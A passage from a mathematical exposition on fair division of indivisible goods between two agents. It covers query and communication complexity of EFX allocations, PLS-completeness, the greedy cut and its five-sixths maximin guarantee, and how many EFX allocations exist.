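| $ab$ | 3.0 | $cd$ 3.1, $ce$ 3.2, $de$ 3.4 |
| $cd$ | 3.1 | $ab$ 3.0, $ae$ 3.5, $be$ 3.7 |
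| $ce$ | 3.2 | $ab$ 3.0, $ad$ 3.8, $bd$ 3.9 |
| $ac$ | 3.3 | $de$ 3.4, $be$ 3.7, $bd$ 3.9 |
| $de$ | 3.4 | $ab$ 3.0, $ac$ 3.3, $bc$ 3.6 |
| $ae$ | 3.5 | $cd$ 3.1, $bc$ 3.6, $bd$ 3.9 |
| $bc$ | 3.6 | $de$ 3.4, $ae$ 3.5, $ad$ 3.8 |
| $be$ | 3.7 | $cd$ 3.1, $ac$ 3.3, $ad$ 3.8 |
| $ad$ | 3.8 | $ce$ 3.2, $bc$ 3.6, $be$ 3.7 |
| $bd$ | 3.9 | $ce$ 3.2, $ac$ 3.3, $ae$ 3.5 |

Suppose the cutter starts with $ab$, worth 3.0, on one side and $cde$ on the other. Without $c$, the second side would still be worth 3.4, so she moves $c$ across. Now $de$ is the poorer bundle, and $abc$ contains $bc$, worth 3.6, so she moves $a$. Then $bc$ is the poorer bundle, and $ade$ contains $ad$, worth 3.8, so she moves $e$. She can stop at $ad$ and $bce$, because the best pair in $bce$ is worth 3.7, less than $ad$.

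Each time she moved a good, she followed one line of the graph, from $ab$ to $de$ to $bc$ to $ad$. The only other local maximum is $bd$, which would have given her the full maximin share of 3.9.

### Cutting the graph apart

With five goods, the cutter can easily ask about all ten pairs. With 21 goods, there are 352,716 bundles of ten, each with eleven neighbours in the graph. The graph's structure determines whether she can avoid asking about most of these bundles.

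If the dots lay in a single row of 1,000, she would need only about 20 questions. She could ask about two adjacent dots in the middle and keep the half that contains the higher one. Going uphill from that dot, she could never cross back over the lower one, so this half must contain a local maximum. She could repeat this until she found one, since two questions are enough to halve the row each time.

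To show that the odd Kneser graph is harder, Plaut and Roughgarden use an adversary who makes up the values as the questions come in, keeping them consistent but making the search as long as possible. While the dots the cutter has not asked about still form one connected piece, every answer is higher than all the earlier ones. The latest dot is the highest so far, but it has a neighbour she has not asked about, which the adversary can still make higher or lower. She can't be sure of any local maximum until her questions have broken the remaining dots into separate pieces. Even then, the adversary can put the maximum in a large piece, where she has to start again.

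Donna Llewellyn, Craig Tovey and Michael Trick worked out in 1989 how many questions this takes. For any whole numbers $t$ and $c$, the adversary can force the cutter either to ask $t$ questions or to cut off a set of between $c-t$ and $c$ dots. To cut off a set, she has to ask about its entire boundary, meaning every dot outside the set that has a neighbour in it.

In the odd Kneser graph, every set of about the right size has a large boundary. Let $X$ be the set she cuts off, and let $Y$ contain the dots that are neither in $X$ nor on its boundary. No line joins $X$ to $Y$, so every bundle in $X$ shares a good with every bundle in $Y$. A theorem of combinatorics limits how large two such collections can be:

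$$|X| \cdot |Y| \le \binom{2k}{k-1}^2.$$

For 21 goods, the binomial coefficient is 167,960. If $X$ contains 160,000 bundles, $Y$ contains at most about 176,300, which leaves at least 16,400 of the 352,716 for the boundary. Plaut and Roughgarden set $c$ equal to the binomial coefficient and $t$ to $c/(2k+1)$. Every set that the cutter might cut off then has a boundary of more than $t$ dots, so she needs at least

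$$\frac{1}{2k+1}\binom{2k}{k-1}$$

questions. That is about 8,000 for 21 goods and 3.2 billion for 41. At one question a second, 21 goods would take over two hours and 41 goods about a century. In the usual notation, which ignores constant factors, the bound is $\Omega\bigl(\tfrac{1}{k}\tbinom{2k+1}{k}\bigr)$, and it roughly doubles with each added good.

The bound covers every procedure based on value queries, including those that don't use divide and choose. Plaut and Roughgarden give both agents the same valuation, so the agent with the poorer bundle judges the split as the cutter would, and any EFX allocation is therefore an EFX partition.

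EF1, which requires only that removing some single good would end the envy, takes far fewer queries. In *Fairly Allocating Many Goods with Few Queries*, Oh, Procaccia and Suksompong (2018) proved that a logarithmic number is enough for two agents with any monotone valuations. The cutter lines up the goods to imitate the sliding knife. As the dividing point moves right, the left side's value never falls and the right side's never rises, so she can find where they cross by repeatedly halving the range instead of moving goods across one at a time. For 41 goods this takes about a dozen queries, instead of 3.2 billion. Oh and colleagues also found that EFX requires a number of queries proportional to the number of goods, even if both agents have the same additive valuation.

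### Asking at random

The adversary relies on knowing what the cutter will ask next, so the cutter can do much better by choosing some questions at random. With 21 goods, she could ask about 2,000 random bundles of ten and start from the best one. On average, only about 180 of the 352,716 bundles are better than this starting bundle. Each uphill move takes her to a better bundle and requires at most eleven questions, so the climb takes at most about 2,000 more questions on average. The table compares the average number of questions this method takes with the number that a method without randomness may need.

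| Goods | Bundles of $k$ goods | Without randomness, at least | Random start, average at most about |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 352,716 | 8,000 | 4,000 |
| 31 | 301 million | 4.7 million | 140,000 |
| 41 | 269 billion | 3.2 billion | 4.8 million |

Her cost still grows exponentially. Plaut and Roughgarden show that a randomised method that succeeds at least two thirds of the time needs

$$\Omega\!\left(\frac{1}{k^2}\sqrt{\binom{2k+1}{k}}\right)$$

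queries. They rely on a theorem by Hang Dinh and Alexander Russell about graphs that look the same from every dot. If such a graph has $N$ dots and any two are at most $d$ steps apart, a randomised search for a local maximum needs at least on the order of $\sqrt{N}/(d \log N)$ questions. In the odd Kneser graph, $d$ equals $k$ and $\log N$ is roughly proportional to $k$.

Because of the square root, the randomised bound doubles only with about every two added goods. It describes how the required number of questions grows, not how many a particular estate needs. Without its unknown constant factor, the expression is only about 6 for 21 goods and 1,300 for 41, far below the number of questions the random search above uses.

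### One hidden bundle

If the cutter wants her full maximin share, her task can be harder still. Take an even number of goods, $2k$, and let

$$v(S) = \begin{cases} 2|S| & \text{if } |S| < k \\ 2k-1 & \text{if } |S| = k \text{, with two exceptions} \\ 2k & \text{if } |S| > k. \end{cases}$$

The exceptions are one hidden bundle of $k$ goods and its complement, each worth $2k$. This valuation is also submodular, because the first $k-1$ goods add 2 each, the next adds 1 or 2, the one after that adds 0 or 1, and the rest add nothing.

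Finding an EFX partition now takes no questions. The cutter can put any $k$ goods on each side, and because the two sides are worth the same to her, she will not envy the other agent. But her maximin share is $2k$, and only the split into the hidden bundle and its complement achieves it. In any uneven split, the side with fewer goods is worth at most $2k-2$.

With 20 goods there are 92,378 ways to split them into two tens. Asking about a bundle of ten gives her information about only one of these splits. If an adversary keeps answering 19, she has to rule out 92,377 splits before she knows which one to choose. Randomizing her questions barely helps, because a miss doesn't indicate which split to try next. She still needs about 61,600 questions to find the hidden bundle with a probability of two thirds.

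A maximin partition is never much easier to find than an EFX partition. The cutter can turn a maximin partition into an EFX partition by moving goods to the poorer bundle. That bundle's value is already as high as possible, so each move only makes the bundle larger. With $m$ goods there are at most $m$ moves, each requiring at most $m$ questions. Any method for finding maximin partitions can therefore find EFX partitions with at most $m^2$ extra questions, so the exponential lower bound for EFX also applies to the maximin share.

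In this example, an agent who misses the hidden bundle still gets 19 instead of 20, or 95 percent of her share. For submodular valuations in general, *Approximation Algorithms for Maximin Fair Division* gives a polynomial-time algorithm that finds a cut in which both bundles are worth at least one ninth of her share.

### Twenty-two bits

The number of value queries measures how much an outsider, such as a mediator or a website, must ask to find a fair split. The cutter and the chooser themselves may need to tell each other very little. Communication complexity counts the bits they exchange, assuming that each knows their own valuation completely and has unlimited time to compute.

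Divide and choose needs very little communication. The cutter announces her split with one bit per good, and the chooser replies with one bit for the bundle he wants. For 21 goods that is 22 bits, while a mediator without randomness may need 8,000 value queries. The only difficulty is for the cutter to work out which splits satisfy her, and talking to the chooser doesn't help with that.

A mediator who asks only which of two bundles an agent prefers learns one bit from each answer. *Logarithmic Comparison-Query Complexity for EF1 Allocations* (2026) points out that any method using few such comparisons therefore also needs little communication. The reverse is false for EFX. Two value queries can replace one comparison, so with 21 goods a mediator may need about 4,000 comparisons to find an EFX allocation that the agents could reach by exchanging 22 bits.

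An EFX allocation always exists, but an envy-free or proportional one may not, so the agents have to determine whether it does. In *Communication Complexity of Discrete Fair Division*, Plaut and Roughgarden (2017) worked out when this takes exponentially many bits of communication. The table gives their results for two agents with submodular valuations, with EFX added for comparison.

| What the agents must settle | Bits without randomness | Bits with randomness |
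|---|---|---|
| Find an EFX allocation | $m+1$ | $m+1$ |
| Find an envy-free allocation or show that none exists | exponential | proportional to $m$ |
| Find a proportional allocation or show that none exists | polynomial | proportional to $m$ |
| Determine whether both can get their full maximin shares | exponential | exponential |

The lower bound for envy-freeness uses valuations in which an agent with fewer than half of the goods is always envious, and each agent strictly prefers one half of every even split. An envy-free allocation then exists exactly when the agents prefer different halves of some even split. With 20 goods there are 92,378 even splits, so each agent has a list of 92,378 preferences, and the agents must determine whether their lists are identical. Without randomness, this requires exchanging at least 92,378 bits in the worst case. If they can use randomness, they can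 instead compare short fingerprints of their lists, computed from randomly chosen entries. If the fingerprints differ, they compare fingerprints of the first halves of the lists, and continue halving until they find a split on which they disagree.

Proportionality is easier even without randomness. If the cutter has a cut in which both bundles are worth at least half the total to her, she announces it and the chooser picks. Otherwise, exactly one side of every cut is acceptable to her. She adds the goods to an empty bundle in a fixed order and tells the chooser how much each one raises the bundle's value. Plaut and Roughgarden prove that he can add up these amounts, as if her valuation were additive, to tell which side of any cut she would accept.

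Randomness does not help with the maximin share. Two agents with submodular valuations cannot always both get their full shares, so they have to find out whether it is possible in their case. In Plaut and Roughgarden's example, each agent has a long list of acceptable bundles, and the agents need an even split that gives each a bundle from their own list. The cutter can still secure her own share with $m+1$ bits by announcing a maximin partition, but the chooser may then get less than his.

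### When the valuation is a short program

The query bound doesn't rule out an algorithm that finds a good cut quickly by reading a short program that calculates the cutter's valuation. Goldberg and colleagues therefore studied how hard the computation is when the valuation is given compactly as a Boolean circuit, which calculates a bundle's value from one input bit per good. They proved that finding an EFX allocation for two agents with the same submodular valuation is complete for the complexity class PLS.

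PLS stands for polynomial local search. David Johnson, Christos Papadimitriou and Mihalis Yannakakis introduced the class in 1988 for problems solvable by repeated small improvements. The basic problems in PLS come with three fast procedures. One produces a starting solution, another gives any solution a score, and the third either finds a neighbouring solution with a better score or confirms that there is none. The goal is to find a solution with no better neighbour. One always exists because the number of solutions is finite, so the score cannot improve forever. Each step is quick, but the number of steps may be exponential. PLS also includes every problem that can be translated into one of these basic problems and whose solutions are quick to check.

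EFX fits this description because of the leximin++ ranking from the existence proof, which compares the value of the poorer bundle first, then its size, then the value and size of the richer bundle. If $L$ is the poorer bundle and $H$ the richer, and all values are whole numbers, a single score can express the ranking:

$$v(L)\,K^3 + |L|\,K^2 + v(H)\,K + |H|.$$

$K$ is larger than any value or bundle size, so a difference in an earlier term always outweighs the later ones. The neighbours of a split are the splits reached by moving one good.

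The earlier example had a piano worth 5 and two umbrellas, of which the cutter needs only one. With $K = 10$, the score is 63 when everything starts in one bundle. Moving one umbrella to the empty bundle raises the score to 1,162, and moving the other raises it to 1,251. The resulting split, with the piano on its own, is EFX.

Any local optimum of this score is an EFX partition, even if it ranks far below the best split, because by the existence proof, any split that is not EFX has a good whose move raises its rank. An algorithm can find such a move, or confirm that there is none, by trying each of the $m$ goods. This puts the problem in PLS, and divide and choose extends the result to two agents with different valuations.

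The circuit might not describe a monotone valuation, in which case an EFX allocation might not exist. Goldberg and colleagues therefore also accept as a solution any pair of bundles where one contains the other but is worth less. Their hardness result does not depend on this option.

### From switches to bundles

To prove that a problem is PLS-complete, one must also show that every problem in PLS translates into it. Goldberg and colleagues start from FLIP, which Johnson, Papadimitriou and Yannakakis had shown to be PLS-complete. In FLIP, a circuit calculates a cost from the settings of $p$ on/off switches. The goal is to find a combination of settings where flipping any single switch would not lower the cost.

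Goldberg and colleagues reduce FLIP to finding a local optimum on the odd Kneser graph. This completes the chain of reductions, because finding such an optimum is equivalent to finding an EFX partition for the valuation on $2k+1$ goods. For $p$ switches, they create $2p+1$ goods: an "on" good and an "off" good for each switch, and one spare. Each vertex of the graph is a bundle of $p$ goods, and the bundles fall into three groups.

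| Bundle of $p$ goods | Cost |
|---|---|
| One good for each switch, without the spare | Twice the cost of that setting of the switches |
| The spare, and one good for every switch but one | One more than twice the lower cost of two settings that differ only in the missing switch |
| Any other bundle | A very large number, plus the number of switches with both goods or neither |

Lower costs are better here, so in the valuation a lower cost becomes a slightly higher value.

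With two switches there are five goods, and the graph is again the Petersen graph. Four of its ten dots represent the settings of the switches. Another four contain the spare good, and each connects two settings that differ in one switch. Each of the remaining two consists of both goods for one switch.

Suppose that the cost is 5 with both switches off, and that turning on the second switch lowers it to 4. The bundle with the two "off" goods then costs 10. One of its neighbours contains the spare and the first switch's "on" good. This neighbour shares no good with the bundle for either setting in which the first switch is off, so it is adjacent to both. It costs 9, one more than twice 4. The search can then move to the bundle for the setting with only the second switch on, which costs 8. One flip in FLIP therefore corresponds to two steps in the graph, each of which lowers the cost.

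A bundle with the spare is never a local optimum, because the lower-cost of the two settings it links is a better neighbour. A bundle in the third group is never a local optimum either, because it has neither good for some switch. Its complement has $p+1$ goods, including both for that switch. Removing the switch's "off" good from the complement leaves a neighbouring bundle of $p$ goods, in which one more switch has exactly one good, so the cost is lower. Every local optimum therefore represents a setting of the switches that no single flip can improve, which is a solution to FLIP.

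### Why this is not NP-hardness

A polynomial-time method for finding EFX allocations for two agents with submodular valuations would provide one for every problem in PLS. No such method is known, but nobody has proved that none exists. The query bound requires no unproved assumption, so the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026 did not affect it. The bound applies only to algorithms that can do no more than query the values of bundles. PLS-completeness is evidence that no polynomial-time algorithm exists even if it can read the program that computes those values.

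PLS-completeness is weaker evidence of difficulty than NP-hardness. With NP-hard problems, it is usually uncertain whether a solution exists. In PARTITION, for example, some lists of numbers have no even split. But an EFX allocation always exists for two agents with monotone valuations. Suppose we could translate every 3-SAT formula into a search for an EFX allocation, so that any allocation found would reveal whether the formula is satisfiable. Then, for an unsatisfiable formula, the allocation would be a short, easily checked proof that it is unsatisfiable. Every problem in NP would have such proofs for its negative answers, which most complexity theorists consider very unlikely.

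Finding the top-ranked split, or any other maximin partition, is NP-hard even with additive values. The cutter can check that a cut is EFX by looking up the values of at most $m+2$ bundles, but she has no comparably quick way to confirm that no other cut would make the less valuable bundle worth more to her.

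## Fast EFX cuts: from additive values to a wider class, 2018 to 2025

For some submodular valuations, finding an EFX partition of 21 goods can take thousands of value queries. A cutter with additive values can find an EFX partition almost as fast as she can sort her goods by value, even when her values have so many digits that computing a maximin partition is infeasible.

### The greedy cut

She takes the goods in order from most to least valuable and puts each one in the bundle that is currently worth less. If the bundles are tied, she can use either. The table shows the method applied to goods worth 8, 7, 6, 5 and 4.

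| Good | Goes to | First bundle | Second bundle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | first | 8 | 0 |
| 7 | second | 8 | 7 |
| 6 | second | 8 | 13 |
| 5 | first | 13 | 13 |
| 4 | first (tie) | 17 | 13 |

The poorer bundle is worth 13, less than her maximin share of 15, which the dynamic programme found. The partition is still EFX, because the least valuable good in the richer bundle is worth 4, and removing it would make the two bundles equal in value.

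The same reasoning works for any additive values. Let $H$ be the richer final bundle, $L$ the poorer one, and $g$ the last good added to $H$. When the cutter added $g$, the rest of $H$ was worth no more than the other bundle, whose value could only increase afterward. So $v(H \setminus \{g\}) \le v(L)$. Because she took the goods in descending order, $g$ is the least valuable good in $H$, and removing any other good leaves a bundle worth no more than $H \setminus \{g\}$. The argument doesn't require $g$ to have a positive value, so the partition also satisfies the stricter version of EFX.

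The order is essential. If she starts with the least valuable good, she puts a toothbrush worth 1 in one bundle and a television worth 10 in the other. She then adds the house, worth 100, to the bundle with the toothbrush, and the partition is EF1 but not EFX.

Sorting takes most of the time. For 1,000 goods, the method makes about 10,000 comparisons to sort them and then does 1,000 additions. Longer numbers take longer to compare and add, but they slow the method only a little.

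Plaut and Roughgarden described a more general version in an appendix to their paper on the existence of EFX allocations. It works for any number of agents with additive values who rank the goods in the same order, as buyers might rank apartments by size. Each good goes to someone nobody envies, and when agents envy one another in a cycle, each takes the bundle they envy. If the agents are two copies of the cutter, nobody envies the copy with the less valuable bundle, so the method is the same as the greedy cut. Two real agents who agree on the ranking can also use it without divide and choose, even if they disagree about how much better one good is than another.

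The rule is much older. In machine scheduling it is called longest processing time first, or LPT. A planner takes jobs from longest to shortest and gives each one to the machine with the least work so far. Ronald Graham analysed it in the 1960s for the goal of having the last machine finish as early as possible. The cutter's goal corresponds instead to keeping the least busy machine occupied for as long as possible. *Comparing the Minimum Completion Times of Two Longest-First Scheduling-Heuristics* (Walter, 2010) describes this goal as arising in maintenance planning for modular gas turbine aircraft engines.

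### At most a sixth of the share

EFX alone guarantees an agent only two thirds of her maximin share. If goods worth 2, 2, 1 and 1 are split with the two larger ones together, the other bundle is worth 2, while her maximin share is 3. The greedy cut instead puts the two larger goods in different bundles and then adds a smaller one to each, so both bundles are worth 3.

It does worse with goods worth 3, 3, 2, 2 and 2. The first two goods go into different bundles, and so do the next two, so each bundle is worth 5. The last good raises one of them to 7. Putting the two larger goods in one bundle and the three smaller ones in the other would have made each worth 6, so her maximin share is 6, and the bundle worth 5 gives her five sixths of it.

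No list of additive values gives a worse result for two bundles. Deuermeyer and colleagues had shown that LPT always secures at least three quarters of the best possible minimum, however many machines there are. Csirik and colleagues found the exact figure in *The exact LPT-bound for maximizing the minimum completion time* (1992). For $k$ machines, as Walter reports, it is

$$\frac{3k-1}{4k-2},$$

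which is 5/6 when $k = 2$.

With only two bundles, the proof is short. Let $w$ be the value of the last good that went into the richer bundle $H$. Without it, $H$ is worth at most $v(L)$, so all the goods together are worth at most $2v(L) + w$. The maximin share $\mu$ is at most half of that:

$$\mu \le v(L) + \tfrac{1}{2}w.$$

Suppose first that this good was the fifth to be placed, or a later one. Then at least five goods are worth $w$ or more. Any cut puts at least three of them on the same side, so the other side is worth at most the total minus $3w$, and

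$$\mu \le 2v(L) - 2w.$$

Adding four times the first inequality to the second eliminates $w$ and gives $5\mu \le 6v(L)$, which is the bound. In the example with 3, 3, 2, 2 and 2, both right-hand sides equal 6.

If the last good in $H$ was one of the first four, the greedy cut gives the cutter her whole share. There are only a few cases to check. If it was the third good, for example, $H$ consists of the second and third most valuable goods. Every cut puts two of the three most valuable goods on the same side, which is then worth at least $v(H)$, so the other side is worth at most $v(L)$.

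The first inequality is often more useful in practice than the fraction because it limits the cutter's loss to half the value of the least valuable good in the richer bundle. If that good is a 20-dollar lamp, she loses at most 10 dollars of her maximin share, whatever the rest of the estate is worth. In the example with 8, 7, 6, 5 and 4, that good is worth 4 and she loses exactly 2.

Requiring both bundles to contain the same number of goods, or as close to it as possible, can reduce the value she is guaranteed by much more. Walter studied a restricted version of LPT that meets this requirement by handing out the jobs in rounds, one to each machine. With two machines, it guarantees only a little more than half of the best possible minimum. Suppose a house is worth 10 and ten other goods are worth 1 each. The restricted rule puts four small goods with the house and six in the other bundle,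 so the bundles are worth 14 and 6. The greedy cut puts all ten small goods in the other bundle, so each bundle is worth 10. The restricted rule's partition is EF1, since removing the house ends the envy, but it is far from EFX.

### Beyond additive values

When values are not additive, a good can add a lot of value to one bundle and none to another, so the cutter can't sort the goods in advance. Instead, in each round she can add the remaining good that most increases the value of the poorer bundle. With additive values, this is the same method as before.

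Goldberg and colleagues identified a property of her valuation that is enough for this to work. Take any set of goods $M'$ and build up a bundle from it one good at a time, always choosing the good that makes the bundle most valuable. Let $S_i$ be the bundle after $i$ choices. The valuation is weakly well-layered if, for every $M'$ and every $i$, no other $i$ goods from $M'$ are worth more:

$$v(S_i) = \max_{S \subseteq M',\, |S| = i} v(S).$$

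In other words, a shopper with this valuation who may take only $i$ goods from a shelf never regrets having picked them greedily.

The proof needs only one new step. Suppose the poorer bundle $X$ receives a good $g$. The cutter chose every good in $X$ greedily from the goods still available at the time, and $g$ was always among them. She could therefore have built $X$ by choosing greedily from the smaller set $X \cup \{g\}$. Since her valuation is weakly well-layered, $X$ is worth at least as much as any bundle of the same size from that set. Removing any one good from $X \cup \{g\}$ leaves a bundle of that size, so what remains is worth at most $v(X)$, which is at most the value of the other bundle because $X$ was the poorer one. The partition therefore stays EFX after every round.

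With 21 goods, the method needs at most 231 value queries, because it checks 21 possible additions in the first round, 20 in the second, and so on.

The table shows how the property relates to some standard classes.

| Valuation | Meaning | Weakly well-layered? |
|---|---|---|
| Gross substitutes | If some goods become more expensive, the agent still wants the goods she was buying whose prices have not changed | Always |
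| Budget-additive | A bundle is worth the sum of its goods, up to a fixed cap | Always |
| Cancelable | If adding the same good to two bundles makes the first worth more than the second, the first was already worth more | Always |
| Submodular | An extra good never adds more to a larger bundle | Not always |

A proof by contradiction shows that cancelable valuations have the property. Suppose the first $i$ greedy choices form the best bundle $S$ of that size, the next choice is $x$, and some bundle $T$ of $i+1$ goods is worth more than $S \cup \{x\}$. Let $y$ be a good in $T$ but not in $S$. Since $x$ was the best addition to $S$, $T$ is also worth more than $S \cup \{y\}$. Both bundles contain $y$, so $T \setminus \{y\}$ is worth more than $S$ by cancelability. This contradicts the assumption that $S$ is the best bundle of $i$ goods, since $T \setminus \{y\}$ also has $i$ goods.

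The word "weakly" distinguishes the property from being well-layered, an older property that all gross substitutes valuations have. A valuation is well-layered if greedy choices remain optimal when every good has a price and the agent subtracts what she pays. Budget-additive valuations can lack this property. Suppose three goods are worth 2, 2 and 4, with total value capped at 4, and their prices are 1, 1 and 2. The greedy first choice is the third good, for a net gain of 2. Adding either of the others lowers the gain to 1, while the two cheaper goods together would give 2. No one pays for goods in a fair division, so the weaker property is enough.

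The method also works when the cutter is dividing a piano and two umbrellas but needs only one umbrella. It puts the piano in the first bundle and an umbrella in the second. The second bundle is still worth less to the cutter, so the method adds the other umbrella to it, even though this adds no value. The result is the EFX partition that the ordinary leximin rule misses.

Some valuations with complementary goods are also weakly well-layered. One example is the camera with two identical lenses, where a bundle is worthless unless it contains the camera and a lens. Whichever good the cutter picks first, her next greedy choice completes a working camera if the available goods allow it. The greedy method therefore finds an EFX cut even though the valuation is not submodular.

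The five-sixths guarantee does not extend to all weakly well-layered valuations. Goldberg and colleagues show that applying any strictly increasing function to such a valuation gives another one. Suppose five goods have 3, 3, 2, 2 and 2 points, and a bundle with $s$ points is worth $10^s - 1$ to the cutter. She ranks the bundles as before, so the greedy cut still gives her 5 points when her best cut would give her 6. But 5 points are now worth 99,999 and 6 are worth 999,999, so she gets only about a tenth of her maximin share. If her valuation is subadditive, as all gross substitutes and budget-additive valuations are, EFX still guarantees her at least half of her maximin share.

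Only the cutter's valuation has to be weakly well-layered. The chooser just compares two bundles, so his valuation can be any monotone function. If one heir adds up the values of the goods and the other has complicated preferences about which goods belong together, the first heir should cut.

### Four goods that defeat the greedy method

An example from Goldberg and colleagues shows that diminishing returns alone are not enough. In it, the cutter has a submodular valuation over four goods, $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$.

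| Bundle | Value |
|---|---|
| $a$ | 11 |
| $b$ or $c$ | 10 |
| $d$ | 16 |
| $ab$ or $ac$ | 15 |
| $bc$ | 17 |
| $abc$ | 18 |
| $d$ with any other goods | 18 |

The first bundle gets $d$, worth 16. The second gets $a$, the best single good left, and then $b$, which raises its value to 15. It is still worth less than the first, so it also gets $c$, which raises its value to 18. An agent holding $d$ would envy the second bundle even if $a$ were removed, because $b$ and $c$ together are worth 17.

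The mistake was choosing $a$, which is worth more than $b$ or $c$ alone but overlaps with both. The best pair from $a$, $b$ and $c$ does not contain the best single good, so the valuation isn't weakly well-layered.

Here the cutter can repair the partition by moving $a$ to the bundle with $d$. The bundles are then worth 18 and 17, and removing either good from the more valuable one leaves at most 16. For larger sets of goods, the number of such repairs can grow exponentially, and the general problem for submodular valuations is PLS-complete. Goldberg and colleagues' method covers all the well-known classes strictly inside the submodular class, so in the usual hierarchy the problem changes from easy to hard between gross substitutes and submodular valuations.

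### How many questions additive values need

A mediator can learn an additive valuation completely by asking for the value of each good, but even this can be tedious. Oh and colleagues mention ten siblings who used the fair division website Spliddit to divide roughly 1,400 goods and prepared a spreadsheet with their value for each one. If the mediator could ask about whole bundles instead, far fewer questions might be enough.

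For EF1, finding the cutter's dividing point takes a number of queries proportional to $\log m$, and no deterministic method can do much better. Suppose both agents value the same two goods at 1 each and everything else at 0. An EF1 allocation must give each agent one of these goods, so the mediator has to learn enough to separate them. An adversary can answer every query so that both goods might still be anywhere in the larger part of the remaining range, which means each answer rules out at most half of the remaining goods.

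EFX takes many more questions. Suppose there are 21 goods and the mediator has asked nine questions, each answered with the number of goods in the bundle, as if every good were worth 1. If the mediator proposes a split more uneven than ten against eleven, the goods may all be worth 1, and then the split is not EFX. If the split is ten against eleven, the ten goods may be worth 1 each and the eleven worth 11 in total. The split is then EFX only if each of the eleven is worth at least 1, and therefore exactly 1. But the nine answers and the total give at most ten equations for eleven unknown values, so the values can shift slightly without changing any answer. At least one good then drops below 1, and the split is not EFX.

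The mediator therefore needs at least ten questions, and at least $(m-1)/2$ for any odd number $m$ of goods. Asking the cutter about every good and the chooser about the two bundles takes $m+2$ questions. The table gives the figures for two agents with 1,401 goods.

| Goal | Value queries a method without randomness may need | Value queries that are enough |
|---|---|---|
| EF1 | 10 | 26 |
| EFX | 700 | 1,403 |

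People often find it easier to say which of two bundles they prefer than to put a number on either. Bu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Fair Division of Indivisible Goods with Comparison-Based Queries*, therefore studied methods that ask only for such comparisons, which also protects the agents' privacy by revealing very little. For up to three agents with additive values, they found EF1 allocations with a number of comparisons proportional to $\log m$, and proved that no method can achieve a better rate. For two agents with 1,401 goods, 13 comparisons are enough, because finding the dividing point only requires asking which side is worth more.

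Checking whether an allocation is fair can take far more comparisons than finding a fair one. *Logarithmic Comparison-Query Complexity for EF1 Allocations* shows that verifying whether an allocation is EF1 can take a number of comparisons proportional to $m$, even for two agents with identical additive values. Finding one can take fewer because the method can choose an allocation whose fairness follows from the few comparisons it has already made.

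The greedy cut also works if the cutter only makes comparisons, without assigning numerical values. She ranks the goods by comparing them in pairs, and in each round she needs to know only which bundle is worth less to her. For 1,401 goods this takes just under 15,000 comparisons, more than ten times the number of value queries, and nearly all of them are between single goods.

Two papers extended the EF1 results to larger groups in November 2026. *Logarithmic Comparison-Query Complexity for EF1 Allocations* gives a method for $n$ agents that uses $O(n^8 \log m)$ comparisons, which is logarithmic in $m$ for any fixed $n$. Dupré la Tour and Igarashi (2026), in *Computing EF1 Allocations with Few Value Queries*, present a simpler method that uses $O(n^5 \log^2 m)$ value queries. Its computation between queries takes polynomial time, whereas a straightforward implementation of the first method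 takes time exponential in $n$.

### How many EFX allocations there are

Finding an EFX allocation requires more information than finding an EF1 allocation, partly because there may be far fewer EFX allocations. *On the Number of Almost Envy-Free Allocations* (Suksompong, 2020) proves that two agents with monotone valuations always have at least two EFX allocations, and sometimes exactly two.

To find two EFX allocations, let each agent propose an EFX partition. If they propose the same one, both ways of handing out the bundles are EFX. If they propose different ones, letting each agent choose from the other's partition gives two different EFX allocations. Some instances have exactly two. Suppose both agents value one good at $m$ and each of the other $m-1$ goods at 1. The agent without the large good must get all the small ones, since otherwise that agent would still envy the other bundle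 after a small good was removed from it. The two EFX allocations therefore differ only in who gets the large good. The greedy cut finds this partition immediately, so EFX allocations can be rare but easy to find.

EF1 allocations are never rare. Suksompong proved that for an even number of goods there are always at least

$$\binom{m}{m/2}$$

of them. With 20 goods, that is 184,756 of the 1,048,576 possible allocations, or about 18 percent. The bound is exact when all the goods are equally valuable, because each agent must then get half of them. For an odd number of goods, the minimum is twice the figure for one good fewer.

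The proof splits the bundles that do not give one agent an EF1 partition into two groups. Some are too small to satisfy her, and the others are so large that she would not accept the remaining goods. Adding one good to a bundle that is too small never makes it too large, so moving between the groups one good at a time always passes through an acceptable bundle. A theorem about subsets then gives the minimum number of acceptable bundles needed to separate the two groups.

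Suksompong uses this difference to explain why EF1 is easier to combine with other requirements. Two agents can always find an EF1 allocation in which their numbers of goods differ by at most one, but in the example with one large good, EFX gives one agent a single good and the other all the rest. When goods are arranged in a line, such as offices along a corridor, EF1 also allows each agent to receive a consecutive block, but EFX can rule this out. If the goods are worth 1, 100 and 10, in that order, the only EFX partition gives one agent the middle good and the other agent the two end goods.

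*Understanding EFX Allocations* (2025) shows that counting EFX allocations is #P-complete for an arbitrary number of agents, which means that a fast method for it would also count the solutions to every problem in NP quickly. The proof is a reduction from counting the ways to pair up two groups, such as workers and jobs, when only certain pairs are allowed. Counting can be this hard even when finding a single EFX allocation is easy. The paper also extends Suksompong's minimum of two. If $n$ agents have the same valuation and there are at least $n$ goods, at least $n!$ EFX allocations exist, and sometimes exactly that many.

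Two agents can also use a lottery when they have at least two allocations to choose from. Suppose they divide three equally valuable goods, so that one agent must get two and the other must get one. If a coin toss decides who gets two, each agent gets one and a half goods on average, so neither envies the other before the toss, and the result is EFX whichever way the coin lands. *Understanding EFX Allocations* proves that two agents with additive values can always find such a lottery.

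One way is to toss a coin for the role of cutter and have the cutter use a maximin partition, putting any goods she considers worthless into the poorer bundle. When an agent cuts, she may get the poorer bundle, but the gap between the two is the smallest possible. When she chooses, she gets the bundle she prefers from the other agent's partition, and the gap in her favour is at least as large. On average, she therefore values her own bundle at least as much as the other agent's. A greedy cut does not guarantee this, because the gap it leaves may be larger than the one she gains as chooser.

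## Fairness together with efficiency: from Spliddit's rule to the counterexamples of 2026

A fair cut can waste value, because the cutter considers only her own tastes. She may put two goods in the same bundle when she and the chooser would both be happier splitting them up. They can both gain by trading afterwards, so the division is not Pareto efficient.

### Trading after the cut

Suppose a woman and her brother divide four goods. She cuts and he chooses.

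| | Piano | Car | Boat | Painting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cutter | 6 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Chooser | 1 | 2 | 10 | 7 |

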